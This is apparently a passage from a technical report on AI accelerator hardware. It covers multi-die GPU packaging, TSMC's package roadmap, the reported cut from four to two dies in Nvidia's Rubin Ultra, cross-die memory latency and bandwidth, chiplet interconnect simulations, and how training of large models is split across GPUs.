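The contrast is less sharp than Hutcheson suggests. The MI350 has more than twice as many transistors as the H100, whose single die nearly fills the exposure field, so AMD also uses several dies to get past the reticle limit. Nvidia has adopted part of AMD's approach. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, Rubin puts its external links on two separate dies, which leaves more room for arithmetic on the two large ones.

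### How packages connect dies

The simplest method is to mount the dies side by side on the package substrate, a small circuit board with copper wires in layers of organic material. AMD used this method for the first EPYC. The wires are coarse, and Loh and Swaminathan put the speed of a typical link between dies at a few tens of gigabytes per second. That is too slow for an AI processor's memory, which needs hundreds of gigabytes per second.

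A silicon interposer solves this problem. It is a layer of silicon under the dies that usually contains only wiring. Factories make its wires the same way they make the wires on an ordinary chip, so thousands fit in a small area. Vertical connections called through-silicon vias carry power and outside signals through the interposer. AMD's MI100 uses an interposer to connect a compute die to four memory stacks at up to 1.2 terabytes per second.

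TSMC calls its technology CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate", after the order of assembly. In the version with a full silicon interposer, CoWoS-S, the main steps are:

1. TSMC makes a wafer of interposers.
2. It bonds compute dies and memory stacks to the wafer.
3. It cuts the wafer into separate assemblies.
4. It mounts each assembly on a substrate.

An interposer has to extend under all the dies it connects. If it is larger than the reticle limit, the manufacturer has to print it in several exposures and join the wires where the exposures meet, which raises the cost.

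Silicon bridges avoid the large interposer. A bridge is a small piece of silicon under the neighbouring edges of two dies, so the dense wiring is only where the dies exchange data. Power and other signals reach the dies through ordinary copper connections around the bridge. AMD used bridges to connect the two compute dies of its MI200 to eight memory stacks. TSMC's version is CoWoS-L, and TechInsights identifies the B200 as Nvidia's first product with bridges of this kind.

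HBM has to be close to the compute dies because thousands of wires run between them. Each Rubin die has its own 144 gigabytes of HBM, which it can read at 11 terabytes per second, according to HWCooling. The HBM stacks connect along the edges of the compute dies, where space is limited. A die with four times the area has only twice the perimeter, so a second die is useful partly because it adds edge for memory.

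Manufacturers can also stack dies. HBM stacks use microbumps, solder joints spaced tens of micrometres apart. A newer method, hybrid bonding, fuses the copper pads of two dies directly and allows spacings of less than 10 micrometres. AMD used it to place a cache die on a CPU chiplet, which tripled the chiplet's third-level cache.

TrendForce reports that TSMC expects to reduce the spacing of its hybrid bonds from 6 micrometres in 2025 to 4.5 by 2029. This would raise the number of connections per square millimetre from about 28,000 to 49,000.

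Stacking two compute dies is harder than stacking a compute die with cache. The bottom die may overheat, and the top die has to get enough power through the bottom one (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, 2026). Many designs therefore use the bottom die for cache.

### Package sizes on TSMC's roadmap

The industry measures the area of large packages in reticles, where one reticle is the 858 mm² exposure field. This area is that of the interposer, including the space for memory, so a 5.5-reticle package doesn't have room for five and a half full-size compute dies. The table combines the plans announced by TSMC (2026) with details from Tom's Hardware.

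| Production | Size in reticles | Area | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5.5 | 4,719 mm² | up to 12 HBM stacks |
| 2027 | 9.5 | 8,151 mm² | 12 HBM stacks or more |
| 2028 | 14 | 12,012 mm² | about 10 large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks |
| 2029 | over 14 | over 12,012 mm² | up to 24 HBM stacks |
| 2029 | 40 (SoW-X) | 34,320 mm² | a system the size of a wafer |

The 9.5-reticle version needs a substrate of 120 by 150 mm. According to TrendForce, Intel expects its competing bridge technology, EMIB-T, to support more than 8 reticles in 2026 and more than 12 by 2028.

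TSMC estimates that a top package in 2029 could have 48 times as many compute transistors as one from 2024. Denser transistors account for a factor of 4, and going from two compute dies to 24 accounts for a factor of 12. Tom's Hardware points out that the 2024 baseline assumes 7 nm dies, although Nvidia was already using a newer process by then, so the real gain would be smaller. If designers used half of the stacked dies for cache, the estimate would drop to about 24 times. Even so, most of the planned growth comes from adding dies.

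### Using the whole wafer

A more radical alternative is not to cut the wafer into dies. The US company Cerebras sells a processor made from most of a 300 mm wafer. Its WSE-3, introduced in 2024, measures about 46,000 mm², or 54 reticles. The lithography machine still prints one field at a time, but extra wires cross the gaps where a manufacturer would normally cut.

A wafer-scale processor can't rely on discarding bad dies. At 0.1 defects per cm², the WSE-3 would have 46 defects on average, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 10²⁰. Cerebras therefore divides the processor into about 900,000 very small cores and routes data around the faulty ones, so a defect disables little more than one core.

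The wiring between neighbouring cores stays on silicon, so data can move quickly across the whole processor. The main drawback is limited memory capacity. HBM stacks can't sit beside cores in the middle of the wafer, so the WSE-3 uses 44 gigabytes of SRAM instead. SRAM is much faster than HBM, but a Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM.

TSMC's system-on-wafer technology, SoW-X, is a compromise built on CoWoS. It lets TSMC test ordinary dies, discard the bad ones and assemble the rest into a wafer-sized system with room for HBM. TSMC (2025) planned volume production for 2027, but the date is now 2029.

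### What limits the size of a package

Warping is one of the main mechanical problems. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree Celsius, while a typical organic substrate expands by roughly 15. The parts bond at high temperature and shrink by different amounts as they cool. Across a square 14-reticle assembly, which is about 110 mm wide, cooling by 200 °C makes the substrate shrink roughly a quarter of a millimetre more than the silicon. The solder joints have to absorb this difference, or the package bends.

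With the same materials and thicknesses, the height of the bend is proportional to the package's area, so a 14-reticle package would bend about 2.5 times as much as a 5.5-reticle one. Stiffer frames and better-matched materials can reduce the bending. The TSMC vice president told a conference in August 2026 that the shortage of parts makes matching harder, because manufacturers now buy from several suppliers whose materials behave differently.

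Heat is another limit. HWCooling expects Rubin to draw more than 1,000 watts, or over 500 per compute die. Ten such dies would give off more than 5,000 watts of heat in an area smaller than a sheet of A5 paper. Tom's Hardware expects 14-reticle packages to need special cold plates, immersion in liquid, or both. For Rubin's planned successor, *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra cooling* (Lee, 2026) compares 0.1 mm microchannels for coolant with vapour chambers, which spread heat by evaporating and condensing a fluid.

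Getting electricity into the package is difficult too. Modern transistors run at less than one volt, and delivering 5,000 watts at 0.8 volts requires 6,250 amperes. The power lost in a conductor grows with the square of the current. One remedy is to bring in electricity at a higher voltage and convert it close to the dies. TSMC has announced a voltage regulator that does this inside the package, with five times the power density of a separate chip on the circuit board.

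### The four-die Rubin Ultra

Nvidia's plans for Rubin Ultra show how these limits can affect a product. As of March 2026, Nvidia planned to give it twice the silicon of the standard Rubin. heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) describes a GPU due in the second half of 2027, with four compute dies of 800 mm² each and 16 HBM stacks holding one terabyte in total. Its peak performance would be 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ FLOP/s) with 4-bit numbers.

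Reports of a smaller version appeared within weeks. On 1 April, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cited a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that production planning still assumed two dies. Four dies would need a package of about 7.5 to 8 reticles, which would seriously reduce yield and raise cost. Wccftech repeated a rumour that severe yield and warping problems had caused the change.

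*Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 30 June 2026) reports, citing SemiAnalysis, that Nvidia cancelled the four-die version because of "manufacturing execution concerns". APH Networks' extract from the article also mentions the difficulty of joining four dies near the reticle limit and the cost of cooling them together with 16 memory stacks. Shilov called the information unofficial and asked Nvidia for comment.

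Nvidia does not appear to have confirmed or denied the change. On 6 July, it told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact," but it was responding to a separate SemiAnalysis report of a delay to the Kyber rack designed for Rubin Ultra (*Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, 2026). Nvidia would not say whether it meant the original roadmap or one it had already revised.

Later news also leaves the number of dies in Rubin Ultra unsettled. In August, TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reported that Nvidia was still considering several memory configurations for Rubin Ultra, some with shorter stacks. In November, Nvidia's roadmap still had Rubin Ultra coming out in 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026).

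The two-die report is probably correct. Commercial Times had described the same design three months before SemiAnalysis did, and the packaging schedule makes the change plausible. The four-die version needed a package much larger than the 5.5-reticle packages now in volume production. TSMC's 9.5-reticle package would be large enough, but it is not due until 2027, the same year as Rubin Ultra, so Nvidia would have had to build a major product on a package in its first year of production. Later articles that present the cancellation as fact add little evidence, since they mostly repeat SemiAnalysis.

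A two-die Rubin Ultra would have about half the planned performance per package. Wccftech reports that Nvidia intends to make up for this by pairing packages on the circuit board. The original rack design had 576 compute dies in 144 packages, and the same number of dies would now take 288. More data would travel between packages, over links that Loh and Swaminathan describe as orders of magnitude slower than links within a package.

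TSMC still plans to produce packages with about ten large compute dies in 2028, so the change to Rubin Ultra, if real, looks more like a delay than a permanent limit. But it shows that a package size on TSMC's roadmap can reach products later than the production date suggests.

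## Making several dies work as one GPU

Older graphics cards with two processors appeared to software as two GPUs, so programmers had to divide the work and copy data from one memory to the other. Blackwell's two dies appear as a single GPU, according to The Next Platform. A programmer starts one kernel (a program that runs on a GPU), and the hardware spreads its threads over both dies. Every thread can read every address, including those in the memory attached to the other die.

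Data from another die takes longer to arrive and must cross a link with limited bandwidth. The delay and the bandwidth limit determine how closely several dies can match the performance of one die of the same total size.

### The path of a memory request

Each SM has a small L1 cache, and all SMs share a larger L2 cache. On the B200, half of the L2 cache is on each die, along with the connections to that die's HBM. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling*, used timing tests and earlier research to work out how a request gets from an SM to memory. If the data isn't in L1, the main steps are:

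1. The GPU translates the program's address into a physical memory address.
2. A circuit combines 16 bits of the physical address into a single bit, which gives the die that holds the data.
3. The request passes through the crossbar, a switch that connects the SMs to the L2 cache. If the L2 cache on the SM's own die has a copy of the data, the request goes no further.
4. Otherwise, a request for data on the other die crosses the link to that die's L2 cache. If the data isn't there either, the request continues to the HBM.
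5. The data returns over the link, and the L2 cache on the SM's own die keeps a copy.

The circuit in step 2 assigns memory in 4-kilobyte blocks and splits each neighbouring pair of blocks between the two dies. This lets programs use the HBM of both dies about equally. But when a program is written without regard to the dies, about half of the data each die uses is in the other die's HBM.

The result is non-uniform memory access (NUMA), in which a processor reaches nearby memory faster than distant memory. Fan and colleagues measured the difference in clock cycles on the B200 and on the H200, a single-die GPU of the previous generation:

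| Where the SM finds the data | H200 (one die) | B200 (two dies) |
|---|---|---|
| Near half of the L2 cache | 309 | 364 |
| Far half of the L2 cache | 466 | 725 |
| Near HBM | 490 | 552 |
| Far HBM | 655 | 920 |

Nvidia's GPUs had non-uniform memory access (NUMA) before they had two dies, because the L2 cache on a large die is also split into two halves. Reaching the far half takes an extra 157 cycles on the single-die H200 and 361 on the two-die B200, so the second die roughly doubled an existing penalty. *DGNA* (2026) reports a similar gap on the single-die H100, with 295 cycles to the near half and 470 to the far half.

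Other measurements mostly agree. *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the B300, a later Blackwell model, a read from HBM took 295 nanoseconds on the same die and 489 across dies. The ratio is 1.66, compared with 1.67 for the B200. *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports a cross-die penalty of roughly 300 cycles for the B200.

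Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia’s B200* describes the penalty as only slightly higher than on earlier GPUs. Its test read from an array that grew larger than the near half of the cache, so the results probably mix near and far reads. Fan and colleagues measured the two separately, so their larger figure is more reliable.

The copies in step 5 save time when an SM needs the same data again. In Wang and colleagues' test with 8 megabytes of data, small enough to stay in the cache, reads from the other die took only 3 nanoseconds longer than local ones. But the copies take up space. Fan and colleagues found that only about 65 percent of the B200's 126 megabytes of L2 cache was effectively available to a program using the whole GPU, because some data was stored in both halves.

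GPUs can hide much of the extra latency by switching to other threads. Limited bandwidth is harder to make up for, because once a link is full, more threads only lengthen the queue.

### A four-die GPU in simulation

Arunkumar and colleagues studied this bandwidth problem in 2017, seven years before Blackwell. They simulated a 256-SM GPU made of four modules connected in a ring, each with 64 SMs and its own memory. They assumed the largest die anyone could manufacture would have 128 SMs.

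They first estimated how fast the links had to be. Let b be one module's memory bandwidth, 768 GB/s in their design. If the L2 cache serves half of all requests, the module's cache and memory together supply data at 2b. With data spread evenly, each of the four modules uses a quarter of this, so the other three-quarters, or 1.5b, has to leave the module. After counting the traffic to and from all the modules, they concluded that each link needed a bandwidth of 4b, or about 3 TB/s, which equals the GPU's total memory bandwidth.

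The simulations supported the estimate. Links faster than 3 TB/s brought little or no benefit. Slower links hurt memory-intensive programs most, which the study defines as those that lose more than 20 percent of their performance when memory bandwidth is halved. These programs lost 12 percent of their performance at 1.5 TB/s, 40 percent at 768 GB/s and 57 percent at 384 GB/s, compared with their performance at 6 TB/s.

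Arunkumar and colleagues considered 768 GB/s easy to build, 1.5 TB/s harder, and 3 TB/s possible only with further advances in signalling and packaging. They therefore chose 768 GB/s and made three changes to reduce the traffic.

**Caching remote data.** In the basic design, each L2 cache holds only data from its own module's memory, so a module that needs the same remote data twice may have to fetch it twice. An improved design adds a cache to each module for data from the other modules, and shrinks the L2 cache to keep the transistor count the same. Blackwell gets a similar benefit by storing copies of remote data in its ordinary L2 cache.

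A kernel divides its threads into blocks, and each block runs on one SM. Blocks with consecutive numbers often use the same data, but a GPU normally assigns each block to whichever SM is free, which scatters neighbouring blocks across the modules. The modified scheduler kept neighbouring blocks together by giving each module one continuous quarter of the blocks.

The driver manages memory in units called pages. It placed each page in the memory of the module that first accessed it, instead of spreading data evenly across the modules.

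The changes depend on one another. Across all 48 programs, the remote cache alone improved performance by 5.2 percent. On its own, the new scheduling had no effect, and the new page placement made programs 4.7 percent slower because blocks that shared a page were still on different modules. With all three changes, performance rose by 22.8 percent and traffic between modules fell to a fifth of its original level. Many programs run the same kernel repeatedly, and the new scheduling sends a block to the same module each time, where its pages already are.

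Memory-intensive programs gained 51 percent. Because they had earlier lost 40 percent, this brought them back to roughly nine-tenths of the speed they had with 6 TB/s links.

The improved design was 45.5 percent faster than the largest buildable die, which had half as many SMs and half the memory bandwidth. A hypothetical single die with 256 SMs is a better baseline for measuring the performance lost by splitting the GPU, and the four-module design came within 10 percent of its performance.

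The paper also reports a 26.8 percent advantage over two separate 128-SM GPUs on a circuit board with a 256 GB/s connection. That figure is the difference in percentage points between two speedups over a basic two-GPU system, 51.9 percent for the four-module GPU and 25.1 percent for an improved two-GPU system. The four-module GPU was therefore about 21 percent faster than the improved system (1.519 / 1.251). The simulation also assumed that the two separate GPUs could share work and memory automatically, which overstated how well they would perform in practice.

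All these results come from simulations with Nvidia's own software, and each program ran for at most a billion instructions. Although the programs ran faster on average with the three changes, nine of the 48 became slower, one of them by 25.3 percent.

### From four chiplets to 64

A ring works well with four modules but scales poorly. Ibáñez Bolado, Pérez Pavón and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and conquer*, simulated GPUs with 4 to 64 chiplets and 128 to 1,024 SMs. They compared four ways of connecting the chiplets:

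- In a **ring**, each chiplet has a link to two neighbours.
- In a **mesh**, the chiplets form a square grid, with links between direct neighbours.
- A **torus** is a mesh with extra links that join the two ends of every row and column.
- In a **flattened butterfly**, each chiplet has a direct link to every other chiplet in its row and column.

The geometry determines the number of links and the longest route. The last two columns of the table compare performance with that of a hypothetical single die that has the same number of SMs and memory controllers.

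| Layout | Links, 16 / 64 chiplets | Longest route in links, 16 / 64 | Performance at 16 chiplets | Performance at 64 chiplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 16 / 64 | 8 / 32 | below 50% | below 10% |
| Mesh | 24 / 112 | 6 / 14 | about 80% | about half |
| Torus | 32 / 128 | 4 / 8 | equal or better | about half |
| Flattened butterfly | 48 / 448 | 2 / 2 | equal or better | about equal |

With four chiplets, every layout performed almost as well as the single die. The ring did far worse with more chiplets, mostly because messages had to travel farther. The average route in a ring of 64 is about 16 times as long as in a ring of four, and the simulated communication latency rose by a factor of 16.2. Each message also occupies more links, which leaves less capacity for others.

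The flattened butterfly avoids this, but at 64 chiplets it uses seven times as many links as the ring. Another version connects four chiplets to each router, the circuit that forwards messages, so it needs only 16 routers. It was slower than the full version but faster than the torus.

Some chiplet designs outperformed the single die. Ibáñez Bolado and colleagues explain that each chiplet has fewer SMs competing for the same local circuits. This can outweigh the slowdown from communication between chiplets.

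The study reports that a torus of 16 chiplets is 2.4 times as fast as a four-chiplet design when both have 256 SMs in total. This overstates the benefit of splitting the SMs among more chiplets, because each chiplet comes with a memory controller, so the 16-chiplet design has four times as many. In a separate test, quadrupling the memory controllers of a 16-chiplet GPU with 1,024 SMs raised performance by only 11 percent, so the network matters too. But the study doesn't report the same test for the 256-SM comparison.

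Three other limits affect what the results mean for AI. The first is that only one of the seven programs, a matrix multiplication, resembles the main work of a neural network. The others include graph searches, a heat simulation and a Fourier transform. With the flattened butterfly, matrix multiplication kept pace with the single die even at 64 chiplets, while a graph search gained little beyond 16 because its irregular reads caused so much traffic.

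The problem size also stayed fixed as the GPUs grew, so each chiplet had less work between exchanges of data. AI developers usually give a larger machine larger matrices, which need more arithmetic for each number moved, so they could use a slower network than these results suggest. Thread blocks went to the chiplets in turn, without the grouping that reduced traffic in the 2017 study.

The assumptions about the links, however, are optimistic. Each link carries 512 GB/s in each direction, based on an industry standard that limits links at this speed to 25 mm. At Blackwell's density of 80 SMs on an 800 mm² die, a chiplet with 16 SMs would be about 13 mm wide. The longest link in an 8 × 8 flattened butterfly would have to pass six other chiplets, which is more than 75 mm. In a torus, engineers can arrange the links so that each passes only one chiplet.

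The 16-chiplet torus result is therefore more relevant to products than the 64-chiplet flattened butterfly result. It may become useful fairly soon, because link layout would already matter in the ten-die packages TSMC plans for 2028.

### Nvidia's link between two dies

Two dies can be connected in only one layout, so only the speed of the link matters. NVIDIA says the link between Blackwell's two dies has a bandwidth of 10 TB/s. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* interprets this as 5 TB/s in each direction.

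Wang and colleagues measured how fast the B300's SMs could read 256 megabytes of data, too much for the L2 cache:

| SMs reading the data | Location of the data | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| One die | same die | 3.6 TB/s |
| One die | other die | 2.6 TB/s |
| One die | spread over both dies | 5.2 TB/s |
| Both dies | one die | 3.4 TB/s |
| Both dies | spread over both dies | 7.0 TB/s |
| Both dies | each die reads only its own memory | 7.2 TB/s |

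A die reads about 27 percent slower when all its data comes from the other die, but programs rarely do that. When both dies read data spread over the whole GPU, they read 7.0 TB/s in total. Half of that crosses the link, about 1.75 TB/s in each direction. This is well below the 2.6 TB/s that a single die read from the other, so the GPU reads only about 3 percent slower than it does when all reads are local.

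Blackwell thus meets the 2017 study's condition that a link be at least as fast as the GPU's total memory. The simulated GPU, with its 768 GB/s links, fell far short and needed its three changes to make up the difference. Nvidia instead built a link fast enough that most programs work without accounting for the boundary between the dies.

The 2.6 TB/s is about half of the link's presumed one-way speed. Fan and colleagues attribute the limit on remote reads to the connection between the two halves of the L2 cache, which also slows such reads on the single-die H200. The wires between the dies may therefore not be the bottleneck.

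The loss is larger for data already in the L2 cache. Chips and Cheese measured 21 TB/s from the B200's cache when the data fitted in the near half, and 16.8 TB/s once it extended into the far half. Using the other die can slow writes more than reads, because an SM can read its local copy of remote data repeatedly, but each write has to cross between the dies. With 8 megabytes of data, Wang and colleagues found that writing to the other die was 34 percent slower than writing locally, while reading was almost equally fast.

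Rubin will put more load on the link, because each of its two compute dies can read its own HBM at 11 TB/s. If data is spread evenly across both dies' HBM and both dies read at full speed, 5.5 TB/s has to cross the link in each direction. That is about three times as much as in the B300 test and slightly more than the nominal speed of Blackwell's link. To use all of Rubin's memory bandwidth, Nvidia needs either a faster link or software that keeps more data in the HBM of the die that uses it.

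### AMD's eight compute dies

AMD's MI300X and MI355X each have eight compute dies stacked on larger I/O dies, which connect them to one another and to the HBM. Each compute die has its own 4-megabyte L2 cache, according to *Fleet* (2026). Requests that miss in the L2 go to a 256-megabyte cache that all eight dies share, and then to the HBM. AMD spreads data over the HBM stacks in 4-kilobyte blocks, according to its documentation, as cited in *Characterizing LLM Kernel Access and Memory Interaction in Multi-Partition NUMA GPUs* (2026).

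The MI300X has four I/O dies, with two compute dies on each. Fan and colleagues found that reads from HBM fell into three groups, averaging 707, 817 and 926 cycles. The groups are about 110 cycles apart, which would fit a two-by-two arrangement in which a request stays on its own I/O die, crosses to a neighbour or crosses twice to reach the opposite corner.

On AMD's GPU, the slowest group takes 31 percent longer than the fastest, compared with 67 percent on the B200. AMD's GPU has more dies but a smaller relative gap, probably because even a request for nearby memory has to leave the compute die.

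The MI300X and B200 take similar amounts of time to exchange a value between two threads. Chips and Cheese measured 116 to 202 nanoseconds on the MI300X. On the B200, it measured 90 to 100 nanoseconds in good cases, probably when both threads were on the same die, and 190 to 220 nanoseconds in bad ones.

According to Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* (2026), AMD's MI355X has two larger I/O dies instead of four, so requests cross between dies less often. This let AMD remove some of the circuits that handled the crossings and use the space to widen the internal data paths. The redesign and faster HBM together raised memory bandwidth from 5.3 to 8.0 TB/s.

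The small L2 caches are the main difficulty for AI. *Fleet* gives the example of text generation on the MI350, where each compute die has to read 46 megabytes of model weights through a 4-megabyte L2 cache. With one user, the cache could serve only 16.4 percent of data requests.

Sharing new results between dies also takes extra work. AMD's GPUs have a fast mode that treats data as private to one compute die. In this mode, if another die needs the data, software has to make the first die write its changes back to shared memory and make the second discard its old copy. Otherwise, the second die may use outdated values.

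### AI kernels that take account of the dies

Most programmers can ignore the two dies in an Nvidia GPU because the hardware keeps data consistent between them, but a program written with the dies in mind can run faster. Version 13.4 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, lets software choose which die stores a piece of data and which runs a computation.

Wang and colleagues tried this on eight matrix multiplications like those in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. They assigned four to each die. With 8-bit numbers and the weights already in the L2 cache, the job took 29.6 microseconds without any placement. Choosing only where to put the weights increased the time to 39.5 microseconds, because SMs on both dies still read all of them. Choosing only where to run the computation made little difference, at 28.4 microseconds. Doing both reduced the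 time to 21.6 microseconds, 1.37 times as fast as without placement. With the weights on the wrong die, the job took 1.74 times as long as with the right placement.

When the weights weren't in the L2 cache, the speedup was only 1.01 to 1.05 times with 8-bit numbers, and some tests with 4-bit numbers became slower. A large language model has many gigabytes of weights, far more than the cache can hold, so a company running one would probably see results closer to these.

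Wang and colleagues also tested attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. Placement gave no consistent gain once each version split the data into pieces of its best size. An initial comparison had shown attention running 1.27 times as fast, but the versions in it used pieces of different sizes. Keeping everything on one die slowed large copies within the GPU. A 256-megabyte copy became 47 percent slower because it could use only half of the memory bandwidth.

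Fan and colleagues got better results by rewriting kernels so that each SM works mainly on data from its own die. On the B200, a group of matrix multiplications ran up to 1.22 times as fast. Attention kernels also ran faster in some cases, but small jobs could run slower because of setup time.

Manufacturing defects make this kind of optimisation harder. Nvidia sells every B200 with 148 working SMs, but some have 74 on each die and others have 70 on one and 78 on the other. On an uneven GPU, one attention kernel ran at 110 percent of its original speed when placement took the SM counts into account, but at 78 percent when it ignored them. Software that relies on placement therefore has to check each GPU's layout.

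In a test with a complete language model, Fan and colleagues ran prompt processing and text generation at the same time on different parts of a B200. Each task kept its private data on its own die, while both shared the model's weights. Text generation became 10.4 percent faster, but prompt processing gained little because it was limited by arithmetic rather than memory.

On AMD's GPUs, programmers can often improve performance just by changing the order of the work. Attention, for example, consists of many separate "heads", each with its own data. *Optimizing Attention on GPUs by Exploiting GPU Architectural NUMA Effects* (2025) assigns the thread blocks of one head to the same compute die, so that they can share data in that die's L2 cache.

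*HipKittens* (2025) applies a similar idea to matrix multiplication. If the blocks of the result go to the compute dies row by row, blocks on the same die often need different inputs, and the L2 cache can supply only about 55 percent of the data. Giving each die a compact rectangle of the result raises this to 79 percent.

The order that was best for the L2 cache wasn't the fastest overall, because different dies then fetched different parts of the input and made poor use of the large shared cache. A compromise order lowered the L2 hit rate to 75 percent but raised the shared cache's from 24 to 93 percent, which made the multiplication 16 percent faster.

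## Spreading one AI model over thousands of GPUs

A large AI model needs more memory and computing power than any single package provides, so developers split it across many. As on a two-die GPU, they try to keep each piece of work close to its data. But the links between packages are slower than the links within a package, and a training run can use thousands of packages.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it in unusual detail. The model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers, almost three times the memory of a Rubin GPU. Training needs several times that much memory, and Meta used up to 16,384 H100s.

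### Four ways to divide the work

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the GPUs run a batch of text through the model's layers in order (the forward pass). They then go back through the layers to work out how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error (the backward pass). This gives one number per weight, called its gradient, and the GPUs use the gradients to adjust the weights. Developers divide this work in four main ways and usually combine several of them:

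| Method | What each GPU holds | What the GPUs exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | a copy of the model and part of the batch | gradients | once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | a part of every matrix | partial results | several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | a few consecutive layers | the output of the last of those layers | for each piece of the batch, in both passes |
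| Expert parallelism | some of the model's experts | tokens and the experts' results | twice per expert layer, in both passes |

With data parallelism, the copies work independently until the end of the step, when they add up their gradients so that every copy makes the same adjustment. A common method passes partial sums around a ring of GPUs, so each GPU receives about two numbers per weight, however many GPUs take part. But every copy has to fit in memory. In a variant called sharding, each GPU stores only a share of the weights and collects the others just before it needs them, which saves memory but adds traffic.

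Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across GPUs. No GPU can start the next part of a layer until it has the others' results, so the GPUs must exchange data often, and it is hard to keep them busy with other work during the exchanges.

Pipeline parallelism needs much less communication, but some GPUs have to wait. The second group of layers can't start until the first has finished, so developers cut the batch into m smaller pieces and feed them in one after another. If there are s stages and each takes one unit of time per piece, the last piece leaves the pipeline after m + s − 1 units. Each stage works for only m of them, so

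**idle share = (s − 1) / (m + s − 1)**

With 16 stages, the GPUs are idle 48 percent of the time if there are 16 pieces and 19 percent if there are 64. Giving each GPU several short groups of layers from different parts of the model reduces the idle time further but requires more exchanges between GPUs.

Expert parallelism splits a mixture-of-experts model by placing its experts on different GPUs. An expert is a block of weights that processes only some tokens. Each token travels to the GPUs that hold its experts, and the results travel back. Any GPU may need to send data to any other, which takes vast amounts of bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware.

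Most of Llama 3.1 405B's training combined three of these methods. Eight GPUs shared each matrix, and 16 such groups formed a pipeline, so one copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs. Data parallelism across 128 copies brought the total to 16,384 GPUs.

### The cost of dividing one multiplication

A single matrix multiplication shows why tensor parallelism depends so much on fast links. Suppose p GPUs, arranged in a √p × √p grid, multiply two n × n matrices. Each GPU computes one square block of the result, with n/√p numbers on each side.

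To compute its block, a GPU needs n/√p complete rows of the first matrix and n/√p complete columns of the second. Each row or column has n numbers, so it needs 2n²/√p numbers in total. It already holds a small part of them, but with many GPUs nearly all have to come from elsewhere. The whole multiplication takes about 2n³ operations, and each GPU does 2n³/p of them. Dividing the operations by the numbers received gives

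**work per number received = (2n³/p) / (2n²/√p) = n/√p**

For n = 8,192 and p = 64, this is 8,192/8 = 1,024 operations. Using four times as many GPUs halves this number, and doubling the size of the matrices doubles it.

For comparison, the next table shows what the hardware needs, which is the number of operations a GPU can do in the time it takes to receive one number. The H100 figures for arithmetic and scale-up bandwidth come from *Good things come in small packages* (Canakci, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and those for the newer GPUs come from StorageReview. The speed of Rubin's cluster link, 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) per second, comes from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The H100 row assumes the usual cluster link of 0.05 terabytes per second.

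| GPU and number format | Peak arithmetic | Scale-up link, one way | Operations per number, scale-up network | Operations per number, cluster network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 2 petaflops | 0.45 TB/s | 4,400 | 40,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 4-bit training | 10 petaflops | 0.9 TB/s | 5,600 | 50,000 |
| Rubin, 4-bit training | 35 petaflops | 1.8 TB/s | 9,700 | 87,500 |

With 1,024 operations per number, 64 Rubin GPUs would spend nine or ten times as long receiving data as calculating inside one rack, and 85 times as long over the cluster network. To keep all 64 busy, the matrices would have to be about 78,000 numbers wide inside the rack and 700,000 wide across the cluster. The required width has grown with each generation because arithmetic has sped up more than the links have.

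Real training runs avoid this partly by dividing each matrix among fewer GPUs. Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of the remaining traffic. For each sequence of text, the eight GPUs combine results that form a matrix of 8,192 × 16,384 numbers. If they do this four times per layer, each GPU receives about 240 gigabytes per step. The H100's scale-up links can deliver that in about half a second. The cluster network would need almost five seconds, and the whole step took only about six.

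With 16-bit numbers, the gradients total only about 13 gigabytes per GPU per step. The cluster network can carry them in a quarter of a second, mostly while the backward pass is still running. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism and, where possible, expert parallelism inside the scale-up network, and use the cluster network for data and pipeline parallelism.

### The scale-up systems in use

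Nvidia, AMD and Google all sell or rent systems that join dozens to thousands of processors with fast links. The table's figures for Nvidia come from StorageReview, and those for AMD come from Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* (2026). Google's figures come from Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026), except for the TPU 8i's bandwidth, which comes from a daily.dev summary of Google's announcement. Nvidia's bandwidth figures add up both directions of each link.

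| System | Processors | Bandwidth per processor | Total scale-up bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | 130 TB/s |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 3.6 TB/s | 260 TB/s |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 3.6 TB/s | 260 TB/s |
| Google TPU 8i pod | up to 1,152 | 2.4 TB/s | – |
| Google TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | twice the previous generation | – |

In Nvidia's racks, switches connect every GPU to every other. The newest switches can also add up partial results from several GPUs as the data passes through, Tom's Hardware reports, which shortens the exchanges in tensor parallelism.

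AMD's Helios rack has the same number of GPUs and the same total bandwidth as Nvidia's, and data also passes through only one switch, according to AMD (2026). Its links use Ethernet and open standards instead of a proprietary design. Helios has 31 terabytes of HBM, compared with 20.7 in Nvidia's rack, so a given model takes up a smaller share of its memory.

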